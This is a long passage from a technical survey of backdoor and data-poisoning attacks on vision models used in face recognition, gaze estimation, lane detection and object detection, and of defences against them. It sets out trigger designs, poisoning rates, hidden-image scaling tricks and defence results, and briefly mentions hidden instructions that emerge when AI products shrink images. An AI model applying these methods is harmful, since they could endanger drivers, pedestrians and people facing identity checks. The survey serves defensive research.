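A backdoor that works in one component may fail in a complete system because other components change or reject the image. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) measured this for face recognition in *SoK*. They built 20 systems by combining two detectors, two liveness checks and five feature extractors. A liveness check is a network that rejects printed photos and screens. A feature extractor turns a face into a list of 512 numbers, and two faces match if their lists are similar enough.

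The study covers 15 attack cases, with at most one compromised network in each. In the main scenario, an accomplice registers with the system while showing the trigger, and the attacker later shows the same trigger in order to pass as the accomplice. The survival rate is the product of three shares:

survival rate = faces detected × detected faces accepted as live × pairs of different people that match.

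A landmark-shift attack on one of the systems had a survival rate of 97.4% × 97.6% × 98.3% = 93.4%. The table shows the range of survival rates for the main types of attack. The two liveness checks, AENet and MobileNetV2, were each part of ten systems.

| Compromised network | Trigger | Success in isolation | Survival with AENet | Survival with MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, false face | Wave | 93–97% | 68–72% | 73–84% |
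| Detector, false face | Patch | 97–99% | 32–63% | 2–29% |
| Detector, landmark shift | Wave | 92–98% | 82–94% | 0.7–1.6% |
| Detector, landmark shift | Patch | 99–100% | 11–32% | 0.1–0.8% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 100% | 20–68% | 15–54% |
| Liveness check | Optimised patch | 100% | 0–0.9% | 0.1–3.1% |
| Feature extractor, changed labels | Wave | 100% | 36–78% | 35–69% |
| Feature extractor, changed labels | Patch | 100% | 18–20% | 20–21% |

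Le Roux and colleagues conclude that a single backdoor is enough to take over a whole system. For landmark shifts, this depends almost entirely on the liveness check. AENet accepted at least 96% of the faces misaligned by the wave trigger, whereas MobileNetV2 accepted about 2%. MobileNetV2 is also stricter with honest users, since it accepted about 85% of clean live faces and AENet about 95%. (The study lists these figures as rejection rates, but the earlier paper gives a rejection rate of 4% for the same AENet system, so the label appears to be a mistake.)

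False faces with the wave trigger survived in all 20 systems. The final match is unsurprising because the accomplice and the attacker present the same pattern, so the extractor compares it with itself. With printed patterns, the survival rate was above 95%, but someone supervising the registration would probably notice a sheet of paper being presented instead of a face.

The patch attack on the feature extractor worked every time in isolation, but the liveness checks rejected about 80% of the live faces that carried the patch. The optimised patch lost almost all of its effect. Its designers had tuned its pixels to activate one particular neuron, and Le Roux and colleagues suspect that alignment damaged this pattern. An image-quality check was less effective at stopping attacks, letting through 70% to 90% of the triggered faces in a preliminary test with three of the triggers.

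Testing a detector in isolation can also overstate an attack's effect on the landmarks. With a fainter wave, the attack on one detector had a success rate of 87.3% when the detector was tested by itself, but in the full systems the landmarks barely moved and the attack survived at most 15% of the time.

Le Roux and colleagues trained a backdoor into a feature extractor with a beige sticky note as the trigger. In a physical trial, ten people held the note up to a camera on two days. The survival rate was about 70% for pairs of images from the same day but about 20% for pairs from different days, probably because the lighting had changed. The trial with white tape on gaze estimators included no comparison between days.

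The one defence they tested protects the feature extractor during training. A backdoor is usually easier to learn than a real face, so they removed the ten people the network learned to recognise fastest. This stopped the backdoor in all five extractor designs, and accuracy remained comparable. A gaze dataset has no list of identities to prune, though a defender could look for images the network fits unusually early.

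### What a poisoned detector could do to gaze readings

A gaze pipeline normally has no liveness check or matching step, the stages that stopped many of these attacks. However, the attacker must produce a false gaze direction that serves their purpose, which takes more than making two images match.

A false face matters only if the software mistakes it for the driver's. A driver monitor can prevent some of these errors by ignoring faces outside the area where the driver's head can be. If the monitor selects the false face, the gaze estimator will still output two angles, because it has no output that means "no gaze". The angles would probably stay almost constant, so a check for an unnaturally steady gaze could detect the error.

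The effect of rotated landmarks depends on how the software uses the alignment. Suppose a driver looks at a phone 45° below the horizontal, the camera is straight ahead at eye height, and the network reads the tilted crop correctly. If the software uses this reading directly, the driver appears to be looking 38° down and 27° to the side. That is still more than 30° below the horizontal, so the distraction timer would keep running. The same tilt would hide the distraction only if the phone were less than about 35° down. If the software converts the reading back to the camera's coordinates, it also reverses the false tilt, leaving only the errors the network makes because the face looks unfamiliar. Poisoning the landmarks therefore gives an attacker less control over the reported direction than poisoning the gaze model.

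### Smiles, filters and make-up as triggers

A printed pattern or a strip of tape looks odd on a face, and border officials can ask a traveller to remove glasses or a hat. *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) avoided both problems by backdooring face recognition models to respond to natural expressions or to filters from FaceApp, a photo-editing app.

The filters made a person look older or younger, smile, or appear to wear make-up, and changed 78% to 88% of the image. At a poisoning rate of 15%, success rates ranged from 68% for the make-up filter to 95% for the younger look. These filters are digital triggers, so they suit an attack on uploaded profile pictures better than one on a live camera.

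At a poisoning rate of 50%, the natural expressions worked on most test images: a smile on nine of ten, a slightly open mouth on eight, raised eyebrows on seven and narrowed eyes on six. With so few images, even the true success rate for smiles could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

Sarkar and colleagues used expressionless faces as the clean training images, so the models' high accuracy, 86% to 96%, is weak evidence of how they would perform in ordinary use, where people often smile. Such a system could misidentify anyone who smiled as the attacker's chosen person, and its owner would soon notice. A gaze estimator with a similar backdoor might give false readings whenever a driver yawned or squinted into the sun. That could be dangerous even without an attacker present, but ordinary road tests would be more likely to reveal this backdoor than one with a rare trigger.

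Existing defences did poorly. STRIP, which blends each input with other images, detected none of the filters and at most 30% of the natural expressions. Activation clustering detected more than half of the triggered images for only two of the eight triggers. Neural Cleanse identified the correct target label for one model in eight, although the four filter attacks violated its assumptions because they worked on only one person's face. Retraining on noisy images brought some attack success rates below 10% but greatly reduced accuracy.

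### Recovering the accessory from a suspect model

Ordinary trigger inversion produces a patch of coloured pixels, but a defender can't tell from the patch what object to look for. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) adds a step that compares the patch with a catalogue of real accessories.

The first step uses 200 clean images to find a compact change that makes the model output the attacker's label. The second step finds the position and size at which each object in the catalogue best resembles that change, then pastes the object onto clean faces at that position and size. The objects that most often produce the attacker's label are the likely triggers.

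Raj and colleagues trained 50 models with backdoors triggered by sunglasses, hats, masks, false moustaches or bow ties in various colours. Their catalogue contained similar objects but not the exact ones used in the attacks. Their method ranked an object of the right type and colour among its top five candidates for 74% of the models, compared with 56% for a search that tried every object in many positions. When they added 101 unrelated objects to the catalogue, the figures were 68% and 38%.

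Triggers made of two objects, such as a hat and a bow tie, were much harder to identify. The right objects were among the top five in only 20% of cases. However, the combinations the method found activated the backdoor on 89% of images on average, so a defender could use them to show that something was wrong or perhaps to retrain the model.

The method works less well for deciding whether a model has a backdoor. In a test with ten clean and ten backdoored models, it caught nearly all the backdoored ones but also flagged half the clean ones. Raj and colleagues suggest that some clean models may have learned accidental associations with accessories. Such associations would be worth knowing about, but they aren't evidence of an attack.

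A version for gaze estimation could paste each pair of glasses in a catalogue onto many faces and check whether the estimated directions converge. This could help with a possible weakness of SecureGaze, whose search discourages changes to the area around the eyes. However, a defender whose catalogue includes only glasses and hats won't find a strip of tape.

### Screening face images with vision-language models

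Another approach is to search the images for triggers without examining the suspect model. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) asked five commercial image-and-text models whether a picture contained anything suspicious, such as a sticker, a digital patch or unnatural make-up. They treated an image as poisoned if at least three models flagged it.

On 200 face images from two datasets, the vote caught all 27 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 6 of the 173 clean ones. With so few poisoned images, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. The instructions also included the types of trigger in the test, make-up and patches, so the method may do worse when the trigger is ordinary glasses, which show no sign of tampering.

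The models performed unevenly, and one flagged 48% of the clean images in one dataset, so the result depended on the vote. Making five queries per image is also far too slow for live video, but a company could screen training data this way. For a dataset the size of MPIIFaceGaze, with 45,000 images, false-positive rates like those in the two face datasets would mean that people had to check roughly 500 to 2,500 wrongly flagged images.

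Wahida and colleagues also report correcting every poisoned image by adding calculated noise until a classifier recognised the right person. But this requires the person's true identity and a classifier trained only on clean data. A defender with such a classifier could use it instead of the suspect model, and at a border gate the true identity is what the system is supposed to find out, so the detection step is more useful than the correction.

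## Traffic cones that mislead lane detection

A lane detector is a network that finds lane boundaries in images from a forward-facing camera. Lane-keeping systems use its output to steer, and emergency lane-keeping, which could still protect a distracted driver, also depends on locating the lane. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first backdoors for lane detectors, with two traffic cones as the trigger. Attacks from 2024 and 2025 use mud, or objects that an image generator adds to the training images.

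### Four kinds of lane detector

Han and colleagues wanted poisoned data that would work whichever method the victim used, so they trained four detectors of different kinds on it.

SCNN classifies each pixel by whether it lies on a lane boundary. This approach, called segmentation, was the most common at the time, and Baidu's Apollo driving software used it. UltraFast finds the most likely position of each boundary in each row of the picture, which takes less computing power. PolyLaneNet outputs the coefficients of a curve for each boundary, as the driver-assistance software OpenPilot did. LaneATT starts from preset lines across the picture and adjusts them to fit, much as the face detector RetinaFace adjusts preset boxes. All four methods ultimately produce a set of points along each boundary.

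### The rotation angle

Researchers usually score a lane detector by the share of its points that lie close enough to the true boundary. Han and colleagues consider this a poor measure of an attack because a boundary that just misses the tolerance counts the same as one that leads into oncoming traffic. The score also covers every boundary in the picture, while their attack moves only those of the car's own lane.

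They propose the rotation angle instead. Let S be the car's current position and G the point midway between the far ends of the two true boundaries of its lane. T is the same midpoint for the boundaries that the detector reports. The rotation angle α is the angle at S between the lines to G and T:

cos α = (SG · ST) / (|SG| |ST|).

The angle is close to zero for an accurate detector, but the cone attack on SCNN produced an average of about 23°. If this were an angle on the road surface, a car following the false lane would be 10 × tan 23° = 4.2 metres off to the side after advancing 10 metres. A typical lane is about 3.5 metres wide, so at 50 km/h the car would be in the next lane in less than a second.

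However, Han and colleagues define the angle by points in the camera image without converting it to road coordinates, and perspective makes the angle on the road different. Suppose the image is 1,280 pixels wide, the camera has a 65° field of view, and the far end of the lane appears 450 pixels above the car's position. An angle of 23° then moves the far end sideways by 450 × tan 23° = 191 pixels, which corresponds to a heading error of about 11° on the road. After 10 metres, the car would be 1.9 metres off to the side, so its centre would still have crossed the lane boundary, which is 1.75 metres from the middle of the lane.

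The rotation angle, like the defended error in gaze estimation, measures only how far the output is from the truth, so a detector that reported random lanes would also have a large rotation angle.

### Two cones and a wrong label

The trigger is a pair of traffic cones close together, one upright and one lying on its side, in the neighbouring lane near the boundary. Cones don't look suspicious on a road, but Han and colleagues did not find this arrangement in common traffic datasets. Ordinary roadworks should therefore rarely activate the backdoor.

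The first attack is dirty-label. Han and colleagues pasted the cones into some of the 3,626 training images of TuSimple, a public lane-detection dataset, and changed those images' labels so that the lane bent the wrong way. They tested each detector on 50 clean images and on the same images with cones added. The table gives the average rotation angles on the images with cones.

| Detector | No poisoned images | 20 poisoned images | 100 poisoned images |
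|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

Twenty images are a poisoning rate of 0.55%, and poisoning 100 images instead raised the error by at most 5°. The clean detectors made only small errors when the cones were present, so the large errors come from the backdoor rather than the cones themselves. On clean images, the backdoored detectors had average errors of 0.5° to 2.8°, almost the same as the clean detectors.

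These angles are a better guide to the attack than the success rates Han and colleagues give. The researchers mention a success rate of about 96% in their introduction, but in their appendix they describe the success rates calculated by counting lane points as "very low" and attribute this to the measure.

### Training images that change when they shrink

If a label traces a left-hand bend over an image of a right-hand bend, anyone who looks at it can see that the label is wrong. Han and colleagues' second attack hides the mismatch by exploiting how training software prepares images.

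Lane detectors take fairly small images, so the software shrinks each photograph first. Some shrinking methods compute each new pixel from a few of the old ones and ignore the rest. An attacker who knows the method can alter mainly the pixels it uses, so that the full-size picture looks nearly unchanged but the small version shows something else. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, had already used this technique to hide poisoned images for a classifier. Hiding the images this way did not lower the attack's success rate.

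In the lane version, an inspector sees a road that bends right, without cones, and a correct label. Once the image is shrunk, it shows a road that bends left, with cones beside it, but the label still describes a right-hand bend. The network learns to report a right-hand bend when a road with cones bends left. This counts as a clean-label attack, even though the label is wrong for the image the network receives.

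Han and colleagues prepared these images from 100 left-hand and 100 right-hand bends. With cones present, the average rotation angle ranged from 21° to 35°, depending on the detector and the direction of the bend. On clean images, the average was at most 4.2°, compared with 4.1° for a clean detector.

The attack clearly works on the networks, but the images are less certain to pass an inspection. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) showed manipulated pictures to 36 people, who overlooked most of the hidden images only when the full-size picture was more than five times as wide and high as the shrunken version. Han and colleagues' detectors shrink TuSimple images by factors of only 1.6 to 4. UltraFast also shrinks images with a method from the software library Pillow that reads every pixel, and the participants always noticed images hidden in pictures made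 to attack that method.

Those participants were looking for hidden subjects unrelated to the visible ones, such as a dog in a picture of a cat. A picture of one road hidden in a picture of another may leave fainter traces. Han and colleagues describe their images as visually indistinguishable from clean ones but don't report testing this with human inspectors.

### Safer image scaling

Han and colleagues suggest several countermeasures without testing them. Developers could choose the shrinking method at random, but Han and colleagues expect this to help little, because an attacker can prepare images for several methods. More complex methods would be harder to attack but might lose useful detail. Developers could also crop or rotate images at random before shrinking them, or compare each image with its shrunken version.

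Quiring and colleagues had already tested a simpler solution. In area scaling, each new pixel is the average of all the old pixels it replaces, so no small group of pixels controls the result. Attackers who knew about this defence could still produce the hidden image, but only by overwriting so much of the original that the manipulation was obvious. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) recommends antialiasing, which smooths a picture as it shrinks. In its tests, antialiasing removed the threat and reduced performance by only a couple of percent.

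The evidence on median filtering conflicts. This defence replaces each pixel that the shrinking method will read with the median of its neighbours. It stopped all the standard attacks in Quiring and colleagues' tests, but Han and colleagues report that the cones remained after filtering. Han and colleagues tried only one image, which they shrank by a factor of 4. At that factor, the detector's usual shrinking method reads nearly every pixel, so the attack may have altered the neighbours too. But changes that widespread should also be easier for an inspector to spot.

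Developers can also check a dataset for tampering by looking for the regular pattern that the evenly spaced hidden pixels create, as Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) do in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*. Their best methods were 99.9% to 100% accurate when the attack replaced the whole picture, and about 90% accurate when it added only a small trigger. The lane attack replaces the whole road scene, so it should be among the easier attacks to detect. An attacker who knows about this check can evade it, so the researchers recommend combining it with one that compares the pixels directly.

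The easiest precaution is to inspect the images at the size the network receives. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this could expose their attack, but they think a labelling firm is more likely to check the originals. Newer systems have the same weakness. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes hidden instructions that appeared when commercial AI products shrank an image, and recommends showing users the shrunken version.

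### Trials on two vehicles

Han and colleagues also tested their backdoors with real cones, using a small unmanned ground vehicle and a Baidu Apollo development car in a car park and on an ordinary road. In one trial, the ground vehicle's detector detected a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, and the vehicle turned left and hit roadside trees.

These trials are stronger evidence of possible harm than the tape trial on gaze estimators, because the false output steered a vehicle. But Han and colleagues present the results as pictures and videos, and don't say how many runs they made, how many failed, or how often the vehicles left the lane without cones. The trials therefore show that the attack can work on a road, but not how often it succeeds.

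### Mud instead of cones

The cone trigger depends on a particular arrangement of cones, whose appearance changes with distance and lighting. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents BadLANE, an attack designed to overcome this. Its trigger is a scatter of brown pixels that resembles mud on the road or dirt on the lens. The scatter's shape and position vary between poisoned images, so the network learns to respond to the colour and amount of brown rather than a fixed shape. A second network adds the effects of sun, shadow, rain and snow to the triggers used for training.

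BadLANE can make a detector produce four false outputs: the lanes disappear, become straight, rotate by a set angle or shift sideways. To measure success, Zhang and colleagues relabel the test images with the intended false lanes and calculate the share of points that the detector places within 20 pixels of them. They don't use the rotation angle as the measure, because an attacker who wants the lane to rotate by 4.5° has not done better if it rotates by 20°.

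Their main test shifted the lanes by 60 pixels. With the example camera above, that is 0.6 metres at a distance of 10 metres and 1.8 metres at 30 metres. They compared BadLANE with their own version of the cone attack, both at a 10% poisoning rate. Each table cell gives the cone attack's success rate, then BadLANE's, in percent. UFLD v2 is a later version of UltraFast, and RESA is a segmentation method. The last column averages nine conditions, including some that the table leaves out.

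| Detector | Trigger as trained | Trigger moved | New viewpoint | Sunlight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94.2 / 94.4 | 55.3 / 86.5 | 64.1 / 94.4 | 51.4 / 92.0 | 70.5 / 92.8 |
| UFLD v2 | 94.9 / 94.7 | 56.8 / 71.5 | 58.3 / 94.7 | 50.8 / 94.3 | 70.9 / 91.7 |
| PolyLaneNet | 89.2 / 86.7 | 61.2 / 78.1 | 62.1 / 85.8 | 52.4 / 85.0 | 67.3 / 83.4 |
| RESA | 96.1 / 96.4 | 54.8 / 88.5 | 64.0 / 96.3 | 56.3 / 95.9 | 72.4 / 95.2 |

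A success rate of about 53% probably means that the attack had no effect. The BadNets patch had a success rate of 52.6% to 52.9% against PolyLaneNet in all nine conditions, as expected if the network had never learned the trigger. The cone attack therefore hardly works in bright sunlight, and the average gain of about 20 percentage points understates BadLANE's advantage in that condition.

Part of the comparison is a little unfair to the cone attack, because Han and colleagues deliberately made the cones' position part of the trigger and say that both the arrangement and the position have to match. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, though, the cone attack still succeeded 78% to 87% of the time when the trigger's shape changed. So ordinary roadworks might activate the backdoor more often than Han and colleagues expected.

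BadLANE made the lanes disappear from the output in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 34% to 47% for the cone attack. When the aim was to straighten the lanes, every attack had a success rate of 86% to 95%, including those that did badly at other aims. A straightened lane probably overlaps so much with the true one that a failed attack can also count as a success.

When Zhang and colleagues left out the weather training, the attack's success rate fell by 5 to 10 percentage points under changed weather and light but barely fell under changed viewpoints. Replacing the scatter with a fixed brown square lowered success under changed viewpoints by another 13 to 21 points. Poisoning 1% of the training images, about 36, was enough for an average success rate of 67% to 88%.

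### The robot trials

Zhang and colleagues tested BadLANE on a JetBot, a small hobby robot, which drove along a straight indoor track at 1 km/h. They put stickers with mud patterns on the track or dirtied up to 10% of the camera lens. An attack succeeded if the robot left its lane. Each cell in the table covers 20 runs.

| Conditions | No trigger | Mud stickers | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light, level camera | 1 | 19 | 17 |
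| Normal light, camera tilted down 30° | 1 | 18 | 17 |
| Bright light, level camera | 2 | 18 | 15 |

Unlike Han and colleagues' trials, these have a success rate and a comparison without the trigger. The robot left its lane in 4 of 60 runs on the clean track, 55 of 60 with stickers and 49 of 60 with a dirty lens. The trials didn't include a robot whose detector had no backdoor. Dirt on the lens could mislead that detector too, so the results don't show how many of the 49 failures the backdoor caused.

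Mud is also a poor trigger for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Zhang and colleagues found that pictures of mud absent from the training data also activated the backdoor. A car with a backdoored lane detector might therefore leave its lane on any muddy road, so road tests could reveal the backdoor, just as ordinary testing could reveal one triggered by common facial expressions.

### Triggers from an image generator

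Scattered brown pixels can look artificial in a training image. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) use an image generator to add a small patch of mud or a traffic cone to the scene. Their method, DBALD, puts the object where the detector's output is most sensitive to changes. Unlike Han and colleagues' attack, DBALD requires the attacker to know which network design the victim will use. But placing the object at random lowered the average success rate by only about 3 percentage points for LaneATT and 6 for RESA.

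At a poisoning rate of 10%, DBALD had average success rates of 81% to 95% on TuSimple and 67% to 76% on CULane, a larger dataset with many city streets. BadLANE did worse than the cone attack on all four detectors in the CULane tests, though the gap was sometimes small, so its advantage under changed conditions doesn't hold on every dataset.

For a physical test, Liao and colleagues photographed two types of cone on closed roads by day and night. An attack meant to shift the lanes detected by LaneATT had a success rate of 57% on 100 images. The rate fell to between 45% and 49% when they added artificial rain, blur or obstructions. If these figures count lane points, as in the digital tests, they may be only slightly better than with no attack, since the weakest attacks on the same detector had a success rate of 47% on CULane. Liao and colleagues did not drive a vehicle with the poisoned detector.

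The painted objects were very hard to detect. A program that checks images for manipulation flagged 59% of BadLANE's images on CULane but less than 3% of DBALD's. A vision-language model asked to find anything unusual flagged 6% of the images with cones and 3% of those with mud. Wahida and colleagues had more success with such models on face images, but the triggers in those images looked unnatural, unlike a cone on a road.

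### Repairing and checking a lane detector

All three groups tried to repair their detectors. Han and colleagues applied fine-pruning to SCNN. This method removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then retrains the network. A successful repair would have raised accuracy on images with cones towards that on clean images. With the dirty-label backdoor, accuracy on images with cones stayed near 70% at first, then fell to 63% when they had removed 400 of the pruned layer's 1,024 neurons. By then, accuracy on clean images had dropped from 94% to 78%. The hidden-image backdoor gave a similar result.

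Pruning LaneATT was no more useful. Zhang and colleagues removed 100 of 512 neurons, which lowered BadLANE's success rate from 94% to 84% and clean accuracy from 95% to 79%. Liao and colleagues reduced DBALD's success rate to 16% by removing 400 neurons, but clean accuracy fell to 21%.

Further training on clean images did less damage but left most of the backdoor in place. After 50 passes through the data, BadLANE's success rate fell by 7 percentage points, and DBALD's fell from 74% to 64%.

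Han and colleagues rule out Neural Cleanse and STRIP because lane detectors have no classes. SecureGaze's search might find a backdoor that makes all lanes disappear, since every triggered image would then produce the same empty output. It would work less well on a backdoor that shifts the lanes, because the false lanes still follow the road and so differ from image to image. A defender could instead search for a small change that moves every lane by the same amount, but none of the three groups tested this.

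Checking the labels may be easier than finding the trigger. BadLANE, DBALD and the first cone attack all need visibly wrong lane labels, however natural the trigger looks. If 10% of the images are mislabeled, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. With only 20 poisoned images among 3,626, an inspector would have to check about 500 for a 95% chance of seeing one. To reduce this work, a developer could run a detector from a separate, trusted source on the whole dataset and inspect the images where it disagrees most with the labels. To catch hidden images as well, both the detector and the inspector would have to use the shrunken versions.

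## Attacks on traffic-sign, object and pixel-level recognition

An automated car has to recognise signs, vehicles and people as well as follow its lane. The 2017 BadNets study included an experiment with traffic signs.

### A sticky note on a stop sign

Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a network that finds and classifies objects in a picture. They trained it on 8,612 images of US traffic signs to tell stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart. The trigger was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, about the size of a Post-it note and near the bottom of the sign. In the poisoned images, they labeled stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs.

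| Network | Average accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.0% | 88.3% | |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

With the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 12 percentage points, which the average accuracy does not show. A buyer who compared the network's accuracy on each type of sign with that of a clean network would have had a reason to look closer.

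Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A single photograph can't show whether the attack works at other distances, at other angles or in other weather.

In a second version of the attack, the poisoned signs had random wrong labels. The poisoned network's accuracy on signs with the yellow square fell to 1.3%. A clean network scored 82.0% on signs with the square and 90.0% on signs without it, so covering part of the sign explains little of the drop.

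Gu and colleagues then retrained this network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a customer might after downloading it. They replaced the last three layers and kept the rest. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. The trigger reduced the accuracy of a network without a backdoor from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor survived in a weaker form because the neurons that responded to the trigger were in the layers they kept.

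### What fine-pruning left of the backdoor

Liu and colleagues tested fine-pruning only on the version of the attack with random wrong labels, where it left an attack success rate of 29%. It's therefore unclear how well fine-pruning works when the attacker makes the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

The remaining 29% also overstates the attacker's success. Liu and colleagues define success as

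1 − (accuracy with the trigger ÷ accuracy without it).

The repaired network classified 87% of clean signs correctly, so a success rate of 28.8% means it classified 62% of signs with the sticker correctly. By the same formula, the clean network in the BadNets study would have a "success rate" of 9% (1 − 82.0/90.0). Perhaps a third of the success rate that remained after the repair therefore came from the sticker hiding part of the sign.

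When the attacker had prepared the network to withstand pruning, fine-pruning lowered the attack's success rate from 90% to 37%, and fine-tuning alone lowered it to 42%.

### Inventing, erasing and relabelling objects

Each sign in these tests had one label to falsify. A general object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and its training labels are also lists of boxes. An attacker can add a box to the list, delete a box or change a box's class, for one object or for every object in the image.

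In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) turned these options into four attacks and tested them on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, a faster network that finds and classifies objects in one step. The training images came from two public collections, PASCAL VOC (20 object classes) and COCO (80). The trigger was a small, half-transparent chessboard pattern, and the target class was "person". Each cell in the last two columns gives the success rate on VOC first, then on COCO.

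| Attack | Effect of the trigger | Poisoning rate | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | A person appears where the trigger is | 10% | 98.1% / 95.4% | 98.3% / 95.8% |
| Regional misclassification | The object with the trigger becomes a person | 30% | 88.2% / 62.8% | 75.7% / 59.4% |
| Global misclassification | One trigger turns every object into a person | 30% | 61.5% / 47.4% | 75.7% / 48.5% |
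| Object disappearance | A person with the trigger vanishes | 20% | 67.3% / 80.0% | 55.3% / 57.4% |

(The figure of 75.7% appears for both kinds of misclassification. The text says that the global attack always did worse, so one of the two is probably a mistake.)

An invented or relabelled object counts as a success if the detector's confidence is above 0.5 and the predicted and intended boxes have an intersection over union (shared area divided by total area covered) above 0.5. A person counts as having disappeared if the confidence falls below 0.5. The same pattern hid fewer than 5% of people from a clean detector, so it didn't work just by covering them up.

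Making the network detect an object that isn't there is the easiest attack because the network only has to recognise the trigger pattern. To erase a person, it has to learn that the pattern overrides everything else that suggests a person, which takes many examples. When Chan and colleagues tried to erase sheep instead, the data contained so few sheep that the poisoning rate was only 1%, and the success rate was 37%.

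The disappearance attack barely lowers mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, because that score gives every class the same weight. With Faster R-CNN on COCO, the trigger reduced the average precision for people from 56.8% to 11.2%, but the mean over all 80 classes fell only from 36.9% to 36.1%. A safety test therefore needs separate results for the classes that matter most.

The poisoned labels are visibly wrong, but some are easier to overlook than others. A car labeled "person" is an obvious error, while a missing bounding box could pass for an ordinary oversight, since annotators also miss objects in crowded images.

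### Further training on other clean data

Many developers start from a detector trained on a large dataset and adapt it to their own data. Chan and colleagues simulated this by training detectors on poisoned COCO images and then fine-tuning them on clean VOC images. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't entirely remove the backdoor, but the results differ greatly between attacks.

After the fine-tuning, object generation still worked in 94% of cases with Faster R-CNN and 92% with YOLOv3. Object disappearance worked in 63% and 51% of cases, respectively. The two relabelling attacks worked in 14% to 18% of cases, down from between 47% and 63% on COCO before the fine-tuning.

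Chan and colleagues explain the difference by how much each attack depends on the objects. Making the network detect a person who isn't there depends only on the trigger. Relabelling depends on how the network represents the original object, which changes if the fine-tuning dataset defines the class differently. For example, "TV" in VOC includes computer monitors and laptops, while COCO lists laptops separately. After fine-tuning, the trigger caused the network to label only 5% of TVs as people, compared with 38% of cars.

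### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

The BadDet triggers were digital. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) tried to stop YOLOv5 from detecting people, using a face printed on a T-shirt as the trigger. The attacker controls training and changes the basic method by scaling the trigger to the person's size in the image, as happens with a real shirt, and by including triggers with artificial disturbances in the training data.

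Scaling the trigger made the larger difference in digital tests. At a poisoning rate of 10%, it raised the success rate from between 31% and 50% with fixed-size triggers to 86%. Adding the disturbances lowered the rate slightly, to 81%, but made the backdoor less sensitive to noise, blur and changes in light.

Qian and colleagues built three-dimensional computer scenes with people wearing the shirt so that they could vary one condition at a time. The table gives the share of cases in which the detector missed the person. The simpler backdoor was trained without disturbances.

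| Condition | Clean detector | Simpler backdoor | Robust backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m away | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| 7 m away | 0% | 17% | 83% |
| 12 m away | 8% | 12.5% | 79% |
| Facing the camera | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Turned by 30° | 0% | 21% | 75% |
| Turned by 60° | 0% | 4% | 29% |
| Dimmest light, first set of scenes | 4% | 4% | 87.5% |
| Brightest light, first set of scenes | 0% | 8% | 58% |

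The percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so each probably comes from only 24 images. Still, the two backdoors clearly differed. The simpler one worked only at close range and from the front, while the robust one worked fairly well at longer distances but failed when the shirt turned away from the camera.

Qian and colleagues then filmed nine videos of a person in a real T-shirt, in a corridor and on a roof, some in rain. The robust backdoor hid the person in 36% to 78% of cases, averaging 60%, which is about 20 percentage points less than in the digital test. The simpler backdoor hid the person in 3% to 22% of cases, and the clean detector missed the person in 1% to 5%.

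The videos don't include a moving car, and driving would make the attack harder. A car approaches from far away, where the trigger is too small to read. At 50 km/h it needs about 14 metres to brake on a dry road, even with no reaction time, so it ought to detect a pedestrian from well beyond 12 metres, where these tests end. Pedestrians crossing the road are also mostly side-on to the car, the position in which the shirt worked worst.

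Driving software usually tracks objects from frame to frame, so it may keep track of a person whom the detector finds in only four frames out of ten. But distance and angle change gradually, so the misses probably come in long runs, and a tracker will eventually drop a person who goes undetected for a while.

### Filters that check each image

Defences for whole-image classifiers are hard to apply to object detectors, because a detector has many outputs to check and an erased object leaves no output. Chan and colleagues adapted STRIP, the filter that blends each image with others, for detectors, but it missed at least 30% of the triggered images even at a 5% false-alarm rate.

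Detector Cleanse, the filter proposed in "BadDet: Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection", checks each box separately. It blends the contents of a box with 100 patches from clean objects, one at a time, and averages the entropy of the class probabilities. A trigger that invents or relabels an object keeps the predicted class fixed despite the blending, so the entropy is unusually low. An erasing trigger weakens the evidence for the true class and makes the probabilities more even, so the entropy is unusually high. Detector Cleanse flags the image if the average entropy for any box is too low or too high.

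Chan and colleagues tested it with Faster R-CNN on 500 clean and 500 triggered images. The table gives the results for the middle of three thresholds.

| Attack | Accuracy | Triggered images missed | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | 91.0% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Regional misclassification | 88.6% | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Object disappearance | 87.3% | 7.7% | 5.0% |

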